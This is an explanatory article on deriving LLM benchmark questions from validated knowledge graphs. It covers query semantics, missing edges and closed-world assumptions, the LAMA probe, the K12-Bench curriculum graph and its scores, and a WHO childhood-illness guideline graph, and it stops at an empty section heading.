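# Building LLM benchmarks from validated knowledge graphs

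## How a test question is derived from a knowledge graph

A benchmark for large language models is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which researchers use to measure what the models can do. Answer keys have come from exam boards, paid annotators and, increasingly, other language models. They can also come from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as labelled links between things. A short program can turn those links into questions and answers. The graph is validated if people have checked its links against a source, such as a textbook. This approach saves work because people check each fact only once, and the program can then generate thousands of questions.

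The program guarantees at most that a question agrees with the graph, so the answer may still be false.

### Nodes, edges and queries

Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, describe a knowledge graph as data whose nodes stand for entities and whose edges stand for relations between them. Each edge has a direction and a label, and the label gives its relation type. One edge therefore amounts to a very short sentence with a subject, a relation and an object, which is why much of the literature calls it a triple. Here is an invented river valley in six edges:

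| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Kelby | lies on | Iven |
| Port Hask | lies on | Dray |
| Iven | flows into | Marn |
| Orrel | flows into | Marn |
| Marn | flows into | Lake Tessen |
| Dray | flows into | Lake Tessen |

The graph has seven nodes and two relation types. Suppose each node also has a type, so that a program can distinguish the two towns from the four rivers and the lake. Any selection of these nodes and edges is a subgraph, and each test question is derived from a small one.

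The program retrieves facts with a graph query, which is a pattern with gaps. In SPARQL, a widely used query language, the name of each gap starts with a question mark, so `(Kelby, lies on, ?x)` matches everything that Kelby lies on. The query engine returns every way to fill the gaps so that the pattern matches edges in the graph. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), the working draft of the next standard, states that there may be no match, one match or several.

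Query languages differ in ways that can change an answer key. For example, the question "Which rivers flow into the same river as the Iven?" can be written as the pattern `(Iven, flows into, ?r)` and `(?x, flows into, ?r)`. SPARQL lets both halves of the pattern match the same edge, so it returns the Orrel and also the Iven itself. Cypher, a language for another family of graph databases, requires the halves to match different edges, so it returns only the Orrel. Hogan and colleagues treat this as a choice between two legitimate semantics, but a benchmark maker who overlooks the difference may list the Iven as a correct answer.

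### Three items from six edges

To derive a question from a single edge, the benchmark maker chooses the relation "lies on" and writes a template with a slot: "Which river does the town of [town] lie on?" The program puts Kelby in the slot, runs `(Kelby, lies on, ?x)` and gets the Iven, which becomes the answer key. For distractors, the options meant to be wrong, it takes rivers that the query did not return: the Orrel, the Marn and the Dray. The program can make a second item from the same template by putting Port Hask in the slot.

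A chain of two edges needs a two-part pattern, `(Kelby, lies on, ?r)` and `(?r, flows into, ?x)`, joined by the shared gap `?r`. The engine fills `?r` with the Iven and then finds that the Iven flows into the Marn, so the key is the Marn. The template might read: "Kelby lies on a river. Which river or lake does that river flow into directly?" The question leaves out the Iven because chain questions are meant to make the answerer supply that step. Lake Tessen is a good distractor because it lies one step too far along the same route. The Orrel and the Dray can be the other two distractors.

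For a "select all that apply" item, the program reverses the pattern to `(?x, flows into, Lake Tessen)`. Two rivers match, the Marn and the Dray, and they form the key. The question is "Which of these rivers flow directly into Lake Tessen? Select all that apply." The Iven and the Orrel are tempting distractors because their water reaches the lake through the Marn. Many benchmarks score such items by exact match, so a response gets credit only if it names both correct rivers and nothing else.

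### Four conditions for a true item

People made a few choices in all this. They picked the relations, wrote the templates and set the rule for drawing distractors. Everything else followed mechanically, so there are only a few places where a falsehood can get in. The central claim for graph-derived items is a conditional one. An item is true if:

1. every edge it uses is true;
2. no relevant edge is missing from the graph;
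3. the wording means what the edges mean;
4. each distractor is really false.

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines correctness and completeness by comparing a graph K with an imaginary ideal graph Kⁱ that holds every true statement about its subject. K is correct if everything in it is also in Kⁱ. K is complete for a query σ if σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ), meaning the query returns the same answers from both graphs. A correct graph can easily lack many true statements.

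Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *K12-KGraph* that the factual correctness of K12-Bench, their benchmark built from a school-curriculum graph, "reduces to the correctness of the underlying graph". On the survey's definition of "correct", that covers only whether the edges are true. The other conditions still need to be checked, and each can fail while the rest hold.

A false edge in the graph can make the answer key wrong. Suppose the surveyor misread a map and the Dray really drains into a marsh short of the lake. The key to the "select all" item lists the Marn and the Dray, but the correct answer is the Marn alone. The wording is fine and both distractors are still false. The item matches the graph, so only checking the river itself would reveal the error. A stale edge causes the same error, for example, if the Dray did reach the lake until engineers diverted it last year.

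Even if all six edges are true, the graph may be missing one. If another river, the Wenn, flows into Lake Tessen but is not recorded, the key to the open-ended item "Name every river that flows directly into Lake Tessen" omits it, and a model that includes the Wenn loses the point. The four-option version is unaffected because the Wenn is not among the options. A missing edge is relevant to an item if adding it would change the key or make a distractor true. In multiple-choice items, both tend to happen at once. For example, if Kelby stands where the Iven meets the Marn and the graph records only the Iven, the benchmark marks "Marn" wrong in the single-edge item, although it is a correct answer.

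**Unfaithful wording.** Someone misunderstands the relation "lies on" and writes the template "Which river rises at [town]?" For Kelby, the keyed answer is the Iven. Kelby does lie on the Iven, but many miles below its source, and no river rises there. The key is therefore wrong, even though the edge is true, nothing is missing from the graph and the three distractors are false. The same template is used for every town in the graph, so the mistake recurs in every item built from it. This repetition makes the mistake easy to spot, and correcting the template fixes all the items.

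A program that works from one edge at a time may produce a distractor that is also a correct answer. For example, it takes the edge from the Iven to the Marn, asks "Which river flows into the Marn?", sets the Iven as the key and draws distractors from all the other rivers. These include the Orrel, even though another edge in the graph shows that the Orrel also flows into the Marn. Running the full query and excluding every match prevents this, but it doesn't help when one thing has two names. If the villagers call the Iven the Kell Water, and a list of extra river names supplies "Kell Water" as a distractor, the question offers the same river twice and marks only one of its names correct.

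### What an absent edge means

None of the six edges places Kelby on the Dray, so the program inferred that Kelby does *not* lie on it. This is the closed-world reading, which treats anything missing from the graph as false. The open-world reading treats it as unknown.

Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy graph about Marie Curie. The graph lists her as a Polish citizen, so the question "Was she a Polish citizen?" has the answer "yes" under both readings. It has no edge for Australian citizenship, so the same question about Australia has the answer "no" under the closed-world reading and "unknown" under the open-world reading. The open-world answer remains uncertain even when common sense suggests "no". *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how such graphs are created, notes that if a graph lists 500 Bob Dylan songs, the answer to whether he wrote the anthem of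 Vanuatu must still be "maybe".

Under a strict open-world reading, then, a graph of positive facts can never show that a statement is false. This would rule out most of the items above. A distractor is wrong only if some edge does not hold in the world, and a "select all" key is complete only if the graph contains every correct answer. Establishing either requires the closed-world reading. The only exception is an item such as "Name a river that Kelby lies on", with the Iven as an acceptable answer. Even there, marking another river wrong requires the closed-world reading.

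The closed-world assumption is riskier for some graphs than for others. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) reports that Freebase, a large collaborative graph, lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it. Under the assumption, those people would have no place of birth. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) points out that an empty query result is ambiguous in the same way, since it can reflect either a real negative or missing data.

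One compromise is to treat only parts of a graph as complete. In Hogan and colleagues' example, a tourist board that is certain it has recorded every flight can safely answer "no" when asked about a flight missing from its graph, while treating the rest of the graph as possibly incomplete. Another is the rule of thumb that a subject with at least one recorded object for a relation has no others. This works well for birthplaces but fails for Curie's citizenships, because the toy graph lists only Poland and omits Russia and France. The safest option is to have someone who knows the topic state that a list is complete or how many entries it should have.

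Even if people have confirmed every fact in a graph, a "select all" question built from it may have an incomplete answer key. Reviewers who check edges one by one can remove false edges, but checking the existing edges doesn't reveal which ones are missing.

### Letting a language model write the item

Another approach is to give a language model a topic or passage and ask it to write a question, an answer and some wrong options instead. This is quick, produces more natural wording, and works for subjects that nobody has put into a graph. But the answer key then comes from the same kind of system that the benchmark tests. When an answer in the key is wrong, there may be no graph edge to check or template to fix, so a reviewer has to judge each item separately.

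An intermediate approach is to give the model a piece of the graph and have it write from that. Liang and colleagues did this for a training set drawn from their curriculum graph, where a model wrote answers to questions such as why a pupil should learn one concept before another. For links between exercises and the concepts they test, they filled fixed templates instead, so that the model could not be one that "fabricates or paraphrases the target relation". This split makes sense because an edge can record that one concept comes before another, which is enough for a template question, but it doesn't record why, so whoever writes the answer has to add something that the edge alone does not determine.

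### The LAMA probe

Researchers have turned stored triples into tests for language models since at least 2019, when *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, introduced a probe called LAMA. Its largest part used up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations in Wikidata, the graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. The team wrote one template per relation by hand, left the object blank and had models such as Google's BERT rank candidate words for the gap. To keep scoring simple, they allowed only answers that form a single token, the unit of text a model reads and writes. The larger BERT model ranked the expected word first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts. The figure was 74.5% for one-to-one relations such as capitals and 24.3% for many-to-many relations.

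Part of that gap may come from the test items. A fill-in-the-blank question treats every other word in the vocabulary, about 21,000 of them in LAMA, as a wrong answer, which is the strictest form of the closed-world reading. Petroni and colleagues tried to allow for this by removing other recorded answers from the ranking, but later users of the probe still found correct answers marked wrong. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) reports that for "Germany shares a border with ___", Poland counts as correct and Denmark does not. *LM-CORE* (2022) found an item on Michelangelo's profession that accepts "poet" but neither "painter" nor "architect", and a template, "X died in ___", for which only a place counts as correct, although a date also completes the sentence.

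Questions can also have faults unrelated to truth, such as containing their own answers. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, noticed that many questions do this, for example by asking which company makes the Apple Watch. The answer was part of the subject's name in 12% of the triples they examined. Removing those triples lowered the smaller BERT model's score from 29.2% to 22.3%, and removing personal names that hinted at the answer lowered it further to 20.2%. Such questions can meet all four conditions and still reveal little about what a model knows.

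Another problem was that some answers were much more common than others. In the relation that places things on continents, "Antarctica" was the answer 72% of the time because of its many small islands. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a comparable set from the same 41 relations in which each answer within a relation appears equally often, and the larger BERT model's precision fell from 30.36% to 16.47%. They also found that for the relation between people and their places of work, the template "x was born in y" scored 40.25%, while "x used to work in y" scored 11.01%. The wrong template scored higher because it steered the model towards answers that were common in the data.

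Wiland and colleagues built BEAR as a replacement, starting with 234 Wikidata relations and cutting them by hand to 78. They removed place of residence because people move. They also removed the materials an object consists of, because Wikidata often lists only the main ones and a correct answer could be marked wrong.

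## A school curriculum graph checked by teachers: K12-Bench

A school curriculum graph can be small enough for people to check every edge, which isn't feasible for Wikidata. To make K12-Bench, Liang and colleagues built a graph called K12-KGraph from 48 Chinese textbooks and had three subject specialists review each node and edge. (K–12 is the American term for kindergarten through high school.) Even after this review, missing edges and doubtful distractors remain problems for K12-Bench.

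The textbooks come from the People's Education Press and cover mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology from primary to high school. The graph has 10,685 nodes and 23,278 edges, according to Liang and colleagues' project page. About three fifths of the nodes are concepts, such as "entropy" or "positive number". The rest are skills, experiments, exercises, and the books, chapters and sections that contain them. The edges record relations such as which concept pupils should learn first or which experiment demonstrates a law. Whether an edge is true therefore depends mostly on the textbooks and on good teaching practice.

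### From textbook pages to a graph

MinerU, a text-recognition program, first converted the textbook PDFs into plain text with the headings and formulas intact. A second program split the text into sections using each book's table of contents. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then read one section at a time. Its prompt listed the permitted node and edge types and specified a fixed output format that included the textbook sentence supporting each edge, if there was one. For the edge `(integer, is_a, rational number)`, that sentence is the book's definition of rational numbers as the integers and fractions together.

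The same concept often appears in several sections, so the team merged the section graphs into one graph per book, then merged those into one graph per subject. "Velocity", for example, appears in the physics books for two school years but should be a single node. A program matched the names, and experts reviewed the cases where books use different names for the same thing.

A program then searched the `is_a` and `prerequisites_for` edges for loops. A loop among prerequisites would mean that pupils must learn A before B and B before A. Annotators examined each loop and decided which edges to keep, change or remove. The search finds only loops, so it misses an edge that points the wrong way if that edge isn't part of one.

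### Three annotators for every edge

The team recruited twelve experienced school educators, three for each subject. Each educator independently judged every node and edge in their subject. That comes to roughly 8,500 judgements per person, although many must have been trivial, such as confirming that a section belongs to a chapter. When the three disagreed about a node or edge, they met to decide whether to keep, change or remove it.

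Liang and colleagues measured how often the annotators agreed before these meetings, using Fleiss' kappa. Raw agreement can be misleading, because three people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the edges. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same label, averaged over all edges. Pₑ is the share that would match if annotators assigned labels at random in the proportions they used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

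| Relation | What an edge states | Edges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| `is_a` | One concept is a kind of another | 1,896 | 0.91 |
| `prerequisites_for` | Pupils should learn one before the other | 3,705 | 0.86 |
| `verifies` | An experiment demonstrates a concept | 889 | 0.82 |
| `tests_concept`, `tests_skill` | An exercise tests a concept or skill | 2,374 | 0.80 |
| `relates_to` | Two concepts are associated | 2,174 | 0.69 |

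Over all nodes and edges, kappa was 0.84. The order of the relations makes sense because whether an integer is a rational number has a definite answer, while any two concepts in the same chapter are related to some degree, and the annotators had to decide how closely related they must be to count.

These kappas are hard to convert into percentages. Suppose annotators labelled 90% of edges "keep", 5% "change" and 5% "remove". Then Pₑ is 0.815, and a kappa of 0.69 corresponds to agreement in 94% of pairs. If they had used the three labels equally often, the same kappa would correspond to only 79%. Liang and colleagues don't report the label proportions or how many edges the annotators removed. They also give no kappa for `appears_in`, the relation that links a concept to its section, although more than a third of the benchmark depends on it.

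Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness either. The annotators agreed most on the `is_a` relation, which the paper defines as linking a narrower concept to a broader one. Yet a sample edge on Liang and colleagues' project page is `(millimetre, is_a, centimetre)`, which is wrong because a millimetre is not a kind of centimetre.

In July 2026, Liang and colleagues released a second version of the graph, which has nine node types instead of seven and fourteen relation types instead of nine. The additions connect the curriculum to the visual material in the textbooks. The benchmark kept its 23,640 items, and the top scores in the paper are unchanged.

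### The five task families

Every item in K12-Bench has four options, of which one, two or three are correct. The model sees only the question and the options, so it has to know the curriculum already. The items fall into five families:

| Family | What the model has to select | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | The concepts or skills that an exercise tests, or the exercises that test a concept or skill | 3,850 |
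| Prereq | Everything pupils should learn before a concept, or the concepts that come directly after it | 5,417 |
| Neighbor | The concepts directly related to a given concept | 4,358 |
| Evidence | The experiments that verify a concept, or the concepts that an experiment verifies | 1,391 |
| Locate | The place where a concept first appears, or the chapters that must come before a chapter | 8,624 |

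An item can be true about a textbook even when the textbook contains an error. One Ground sample quotes an exercise in which pupils write the equation for the beta decay of polonium-210, and the model must name the method they are practising. Polonium-210 actually undergoes alpha decay, but the obvious answer, writing nuclear equations, is still correct because the question is about the exercise.

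A sample Evidence question has a different weakness, because a model can pick an option by matching words, without knowing any chemistry. The question asks which experiment verifies the salt bridge, a component of some batteries, and one option is an experiment on "the role of the salt bridge". Some LAMA questions had a similar weakness because they contained the answer, such as "Apple" in "Apple Watch".

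### Building one prerequisite item

Another sample is a question about which foundations a pupil needs before learning about entropy. The graph contains the edge `(microstates and macrostates, prerequisites_for, entropy)`. A microstate is one exact arrangement of a system's particles, and a macrostate is the overall condition, such as a temperature and pressure, that many arrangements share. The textbook describes entropy using the number of microstates in a macrostate, so the edge is reasonable.

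The program first collects every node from which a chain of `prerequisites_for` edges leads to entropy. This set, called the prerequisite closure, includes both direct and indirect prerequisites. The program then chooses how many correct options to show, varying the number from item to item so that answer keys with one, two and three correct options are as balanced as the graph allows. If it shows only "microstates and macrostates", it needs three distractors.

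The program searches for candidates in layers, starting with the part of the graph closest to the question. For a prerequisite question, the first layers hold concepts that come after entropy and concepts just outside the closure. If these yield too few candidates, the program widens the search to the same section, then the same chapter, book and stage of schooling, and finally the whole subject. This usually produces 8 to 20 candidates.

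Within each layer, the program ranks the candidates with an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. The score of a candidate c is

½ · [sim(c, question) + max sim(c, correct answer)]

where the second term uses whichever correct answer is most similar to c. Candidates that resemble both the question and an answer come first, which makes the distractors tempting.

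The program then removes correct answers and names that are almost identical to one another. Further rules remove candidates that would be correct under a looser reading of the question. GPT-5.2 does the final filtering. It receives the question, the correct answers and one candidate at a time, with a prompt to judge like an experienced teacher and label as invalid any candidate that could be correct under any reasonable interpretation. The program discards the candidates labeled invalid.

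The finished item reads, in translation: "To master entropy in physics, which foundations should you have first?" The options are:

- A. Microstates and macrostates
- B. The principle of entropy increase
- C. The second law of thermodynamics
- D. The equivalence of work and heat

B is a good distractor because nobody can understand the principle of entropy increase without knowing what entropy is. C is less safe because many physics courses introduce entropy through the second law, so a teacher could reasonably call the law a prerequisite. If the graph has no edge for this, as supposed here, that teacher's answer would be scored as wrong.

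### Is K12-Bench free of language models?

Liang and colleagues describe the questions and distractors as "graph-derived rather than LLM-generated", which is true of their wording. The answer key also comes from the graph. But GPT-5.2 proposed the graph's nodes and edges, and it can veto any distractor at the end. People reviewed every edge it proposed but only a sample of its decisions about distractors.

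The veto can't change an answer key, which limits the damage it can do. If GPT-5.2 accepts a correct option as a distractor, the item counts a correct answer as wrong. If it rejects a good distractor, a weaker candidate may take its place and make the item easier. In both cases the benchmark reflects GPT-5.2's opinion of what is clearly wrong, and GPT-5.2 is also one of the models that Liang and colleagues tested.

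The filter is there because a relation missing from this graph can't safely be assumed false. The proportion of candidates that GPT-5.2 rejects would therefore roughly indicate how many true edges are missing, at least near the correct answers, but Liang and colleagues do not report it.

### What the spot check measured

Reviewers checked 15% of the benchmark, about 3,500 items spread across task families, subjects and school years. They found 98.4% fully correct. Most of the problems in the rest were ambiguous wording or borderline distractors.

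The reviewers checked whether the question, the key and the distractors were consistent with the graph, so the 98.4% measures agreement with the graph. It is expected to be high because a program computed every key from the graph. It isn't comparable with error rates from audits that look up the answers independently.

Liang and colleagues applied a similar check to K12-Train, the training set drawn from the same graph. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B wrote about 84% of its 2,267 question-and-answer pairs. Reviewers checked a 10% sample and found 96.9% of those pairs fully correct. Only about seven of the 227 sampled pairs were faulty, so the difference from 98.4% could be partly chance. The reviewers also judged other qualities, including whether the explanation suited the pupil's age.

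A language model can hide a mistake in the graph when it turns an edge into a question. Given the incorrect edge `(millimetre, is_a, centimetre)`, which means that a millimetre is a kind of centimetre, Qwen3 asked why the millimetre is a smaller unit than the centimetre and answered that one centimetre equals ten millimetres. The question-answer pair is fine, so a reviewer who reads it has no reason to suspect the edge. A template would have turned the same edge into obvious nonsense, and someone might have noticed the mistake.

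The training pairs seem useful. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on K12-Train and on equally large samples from eight general training sets. On questions from China's college entrance exam, Qwen3-4B scored 1,010 points in total after training on K12-Train and 986 after training on the best of the others. On a second benchmark, EduEval, the scores were 66.76 and 66.70, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated training runs.

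### Edges that nobody looked for

The annotators could keep, change or remove what GPT-5.2 had extracted, but they could not add edges. Liang and colleagues report no test for missing edges. They could have asked a few teachers to list the prerequisites in some sections from scratch and then counted how many the graph contains.

The graph probably has gaps. The extraction prompt told GPT-5.2 to prefer quality to quantity and to leave out "trivial details", so some true edges are missing by design. *LearnOpt* (2026), which builds graphs of exam material, notes that extracting prerequisites automatically usually takes considerable human correction. The graph is also sparse, with 4,070 edges for 6,579 concepts in the two relations behind the Neighbor family, `is_a` and `relates_to`. Each edge touches two concepts, so the average concept has about 1.2 direct neighbours through these relations.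 A textbook section usually connects its main concept to more than that.

This also limits the paper's claim that failures are "localizable to specific graph edges". The claim holds when an edge is wrong, because someone who doubts an answer can look up the subgraph behind the item, find the edge and read the textbook sentence attached to it, if GPT-5.2 supplied one. But a missing edge or a poor decision by the distractor filter leaves nothing to look up.

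*Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026), a later paper describing a system that builds a similar graph for Indian schools, criticises the review for a different reason. It points out that people verified K12-KGraph only once and that their corrections "do not appear to persist as rules". If GPT-5.2 reads a revised edition of a textbook, it can repeat every mistake that the annotators corrected for the old edition, and they would have to find them all again.

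In Curriculum Brain, a reviewer who rejects a chapter can give a reason, which the system stores as a rule for later runs. Nobody used this feature in the 241 runs that Tamboli and colleagues report, so there is no evidence yet that it works. Their review was also much more limited, with the first author as the only reviewer.

Unlike K12-KGraph, their system tests for omissions. It generates a list of concepts and skills from official curriculum documents, extracts a second list from the textbook and reports what the first list lacks. The test is limited because a language model produces both lists and the test doesn't cover prerequisite edges.

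Tamboli and colleagues also avoid building the graph from textbook prose because it contains many terms that look like concepts but that the curriculum doesn't target. This is less of a problem for K12-KGraph, whose annotators could remove such nodes one by one.

### How models score

Liang and colleagues tested ten models and scored them by exact match. There are 15 ways to choose at least one of four options, so random guessing would score about 6.7%. Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored highest, at 57.1%. The best open model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 46.4%, and GPT-5.2 reached 42.8%. Models had to reply with letters only, within 32 tokens, which left no room to reason in writing.

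The paper also reports F1, which gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of ticked options that are correct, with recall, the share of correct options that the model ticked:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is only A and the model selects A and B, precision is ½, recall is 1, F1 is ⅔, and exact match is 0.

Exact match and F1 can lead to different conclusions. Meta's Llama-3-8B had an F1 of 52.6%, against 36.4% for random guessing, so it seems to have learned something about the structure of the curriculum but to select too many answers. Its exact match was 7.2%, barely above chance, and Liang and colleagues conclude that small open models have learned nothing about that structure.

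In September, the same group tested newer models on K12-Bench, along with models it had trained for education (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *OmniEdu*). Its 27-billion-parameter model, OmniEdu-27B, came first with 63.1%. The best general model, Kimi-K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55.0%, so none of the newer general models in that test beat Gemini-3-Flash's score from May.

The column headings in the September table's breakdown by family appear to be in the wrong order. With the printed headings, GPT-5.4's scores average 39.9% when weighted by the number of items in each family, but the paper reports 43.2% overall. If the columns are in alphabetical order (Evidence, Ground, Locate, Neighbor, Prereq), the weighted averages match the overall scores of all five proprietary models to within 0.01 points, though OmniEdu-27B's is still off by 0.4 points. The table below uses the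 alphabetical order for the September results. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash are from May.

| Exact match, % | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Kimi-K3 | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3.5-4B | OmniEdu-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate | 70.1 | 70.1 | 78.8 | 82.0 | 81.7 | 66.8 | 75.9 |
| Ground | 50.8 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 41.5 | 73.7 |
| Evidence | 41.6 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 57.2 | 47.4 | 47.2 | 70.8 |
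| Prereq | 17.9 | 22.4 | 31.0 | 37.8 | 34.8 | 15.5 | 48.8 |
| Neighbor | 13.1 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 33.4 | 28.5 | 46.3 |
| Overall | 42.8 | 43.2 | 48.6 | 55.0 | 57.1 | 42.7 | 63.1 |

Kimi-K3 beats Gemini-3-Flash or comes within a tenth of a point of it on four of the five families. Its overall score is lower only because of Neighbor, so it matters what the Neighbor items measure.

### Why Neighbor scores are so low

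In the May test, the proprietary models scored between 10% and 33% on Neighbor. Liang and colleagues think that models don't understand how concepts relate to one another. Another possibility is that the models know the concepts well enough, but the graph's distinction between "directly related" and "two steps away" is arbitrary.

The sample item on the project page supports the second explanation. It asks which concepts are directly related to polyploidy (having more than two sets of chromosomes), "including classification relations or close association". The options are triploid sterility, tetraploids, chromosome sets and the artificial induction of polyploidy. A biology teacher could defend selecting all four, but no answer key in K12-Bench has more than three correct options, so anyone who selects all four would get the item wrong.

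The way the team built the graph makes such items likely. The annotators agreed least about `relates_to`, and they judged only edges that GPT-5.2 had already proposed. The distance between two concepts also depends on how finely the model divides the material, and, as *LearnOpt* notes, language models split concepts differently from one run to the next. If one run puts an extra node between two adjacent concepts, they become two steps apart, even though the textbook hasn't changed. The distractors for Neighbor come mainly from concepts two steps away, starting with those most similar to the question and the correct answers, which is where edges are most likely to be missing.

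The scores also suggest this. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6-Sol, OpenAI's models improved from 17.9% to 31.0% on Prereq and from 70.1% to 78.8% on Locate, but fell slightly on Neighbor. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, scored half as high as GPT-5.6-Sol on Prereq but two and a half times as high on Neighbor. Its higher Neighbor score is unlikely to come from better knowledge of which scientific concepts are related.

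Many models probably tick too many options. The F1 for random guessing depends only on how many correct options the items have. For Neighbor it is 41.3%, which implies that a model that always ticked all four options would have an F1 of about 54% and an exact match of zero. GPT-5.2 wasn't very far from that, with an F1 of 60.0% and an exact match of 13.1%. GPT-5.2 had itself approved the distractors as clearly wrong when it acted as the filter, but it could see the correct answers then.

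Some evidence supports the first explanation too. Gemini-3-Flash scored more than twice as high on Neighbor as any other model in the May test, and training on educational material raised the 27-billion-parameter model from 28.2% to 46.3%. So the line isn't random, and models can partly learn where it runs. But they may also be learning to select fewer options. Gemini-3-Flash's F1 on Neighbor was 63.5%, only 3.5 points above GPT-5.2's. On Prereq, its exact match was almost double GPT-5.2's, but its F1 was slightly lower.

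The arbitrary line probably explains most of the low Neighbor scores, and two simple tests would help check this. One is to score the items that depend only on `is_a` separately from those that depend on `relates_to`. If models do well on the first group and badly on the second, the vague relation is causing the low scores. The other is to give a few hundred Neighbor items to teachers who haven't seen the graph. Liang and colleagues report no human scores for K12-Bench, so nobody knows whether teachers of this curriculum would do better than 33%.

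## A clinical guideline turned into a graph by one physician: the WHO childhood illness test

In *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025) of the Gates Foundation wanted to test how well language models know the World Health Organization's rules for treating sick children. A physician on the team wrote the whole graph of these rules by hand, whereas a language model drafted K12-KGraph and teachers reviewed it. A program then turned the physician's graph into 432 multiple-choice questions. The researchers argue that the questions are accurate because the physician's graph is accurate. But one of the five sample questions in their paper has the wrong answer key, and another has distractors that a health worker could defend.

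### Turning flowcharts into edges

The rules come from WHO's *Integrated Management of Childhood Illness* (IMCI, 2014), an 80-page booklet of charts. A health worker checks a child for signs, uses them to choose one or more classifications, and follows the instructions for each. In a child with a cough, for example, fast breathing or chest indrawing means pneumonia, and the child gets oral amoxicillin for five days and comes back after three days. The colour of each row shows its urgency. Pink rows mostly call for referral to a hospital, yellow rows for a specific treatment such as an antibiotic, and green rows for care at home.

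Lundin and colleagues' graph has 213 nodes of five types. Conditions are at the centre, and each of the four edge types connects them to one of the others:

| Node type | Nodes | Edge type | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 31 | | |
| Symptom | 79 | `INDICATES`, from symptom to condition | 118 in each direction |
| Treatment | 84 | `TREAT`, from condition to treatment | 130 |
| Follow-up | 15 | `FOLLOW`, from condition to follow-up | 29 |
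| Severity | 4 | `TRIAGE`, from condition to severity | 37 |

The paper gives the number of edges only as "300+". If the program writes one question per edge, and two for each symptom edge, the total is 314.

The team found that PDF parsers and language models could not extract these edges reliably. Plain text loses most of a flowchart's layout, which carries much of the meaning: which signs share a row with which classification, what colour the row is and which branch leads to it.

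A co-author with more than 15 years of clinical practice, including work with IMCI in sub-Saharan Africa, encoded the charts by hand. The physician noted the entities and possible relations on each page, then recorded the edges in a fixed format and compared them with the booklet to find any missing ones. K12-KGraph's annotators did not make this comparison. Finally, the physician resolved cases where a chart implied a condition that no single edge could express, and added explanatory notes.

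Under the WHO guideline, a child has "some dehydration" if at least two of four signs are present: restlessness, sunken eyes, eager drinking and skin that goes back slowly after a pinch. A child with sunken eyes and no other sign is classified as "no dehydration". But if the graph has an edge from sunken eyes to Some Dehydration, the program can generate a question about what a child with sunken eyes is most likely to have and count "some dehydration" as the correct answer. A note in the graph about the two-sign requirement doesn't prevent this unless the program also includes the note in the question.

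### From an edge to a question

The program follows the edges of each condition. It has four templates for every question type, such as "When should a [age] old child with [condition] return for follow-up?" It picks a random age within the condition's range, which is either under two months or from two months to five years. It then draws three distractors at random from nodes of the same type as the answer, using only those that belong to conditions in the same age range. This is meant to stop a question about a three-year-old from offering treatments for newborns.

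Lundin and colleagues claim that questions made this way cover every relationship in the guideline, vary too much in wording for a model to memorise, and are valid because an expert wrote the graph.

### Does the test cover the guideline?

The program tests every edge in the graph, but this covers every relationship in the guideline only if the graph has an edge for each one.

The claim looks about right for follow-up visits. The charts contain about 28 follow-up instructions, and the benchmark has 29 follow-up questions. The number of conditions is less clear. The main text gives 31, but 31 conditions can't have 37 severity edges unless some have two severities. An appendix gives 38, which matches the booklet better.

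Much of the booklet doesn't fit any of the four edge types, though, including the tables of drug doses by age and weight, the volumes of rehydration fluid, the vaccination schedule and the lists of signs that mean a mother should bring her child back immediately. The 432 questions therefore don't test whether a model can give the right dose of amoxicillin for a ten-month-old.

The graph also represents exceptions poorly. WHO tells health workers to give iron for anaemia, but not to a child with severe malnutrition who is receiving therapeutic food. This rule depends on both anaemia and malnutrition, but a `TREAT` edge can include only one condition.

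Each question tests a single edge. Lundin and colleagues compare the questions to unit tests in software, which check one component at a time, and suggest that integration tests could follow a whole chain from symptom to condition, treatment and follow-up.

### Trillions of possible questions

If a benchmark's questions appear in a model's training data, the model may simply recall the answers. The harness can avoid this by writing new questions for each test. The first version of the paper put the number of possible questions at 3.3 trillion, and the current version keeps that estimate in an appendix. The formula behind it is

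V = Σ Q × T × A × D

where the sum runs over all conditions and question types. Q is the number of basic questions, T the number of templates, A the number of ages and D the number of possible sets of three distractors.

This formula can't produce trillions. The appendix lists 438 basic questions (slightly more than the main text), four templates and 35 ages. Even if every question could use any three of 83 treatments as distractors, there would be only 91,881 possible sets. The total would be 438 × 4 × 35 × 91,881, or about 5.6 billion, roughly 1/600 of the published figure.

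Many of those billions of questions would also make no clinical sense. The current version states that clinical constraints on age, condition and distractors limit the number of valid questions, but it gives no new estimate. Most of the valid ones would repeat another question with different wrong answers.

The questions are based on only about 314 facts, however many questions there are. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn these facts from the booklet and that rewording the questions doesn't prevent this. This seems less of a problem here than in most benchmarks, because a model that advises health workers ought to know the booklet.

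They also suggest testing models on guidelines published after their training, to separate clinical reasoning from memory. This might work for some edges. But nobody can deduce that WHO has changed a follow-up visit from five days to three, so a low score on such questions might only mean that the model wasn't trained on the new edition.

### Five sample questions compared with the booklet

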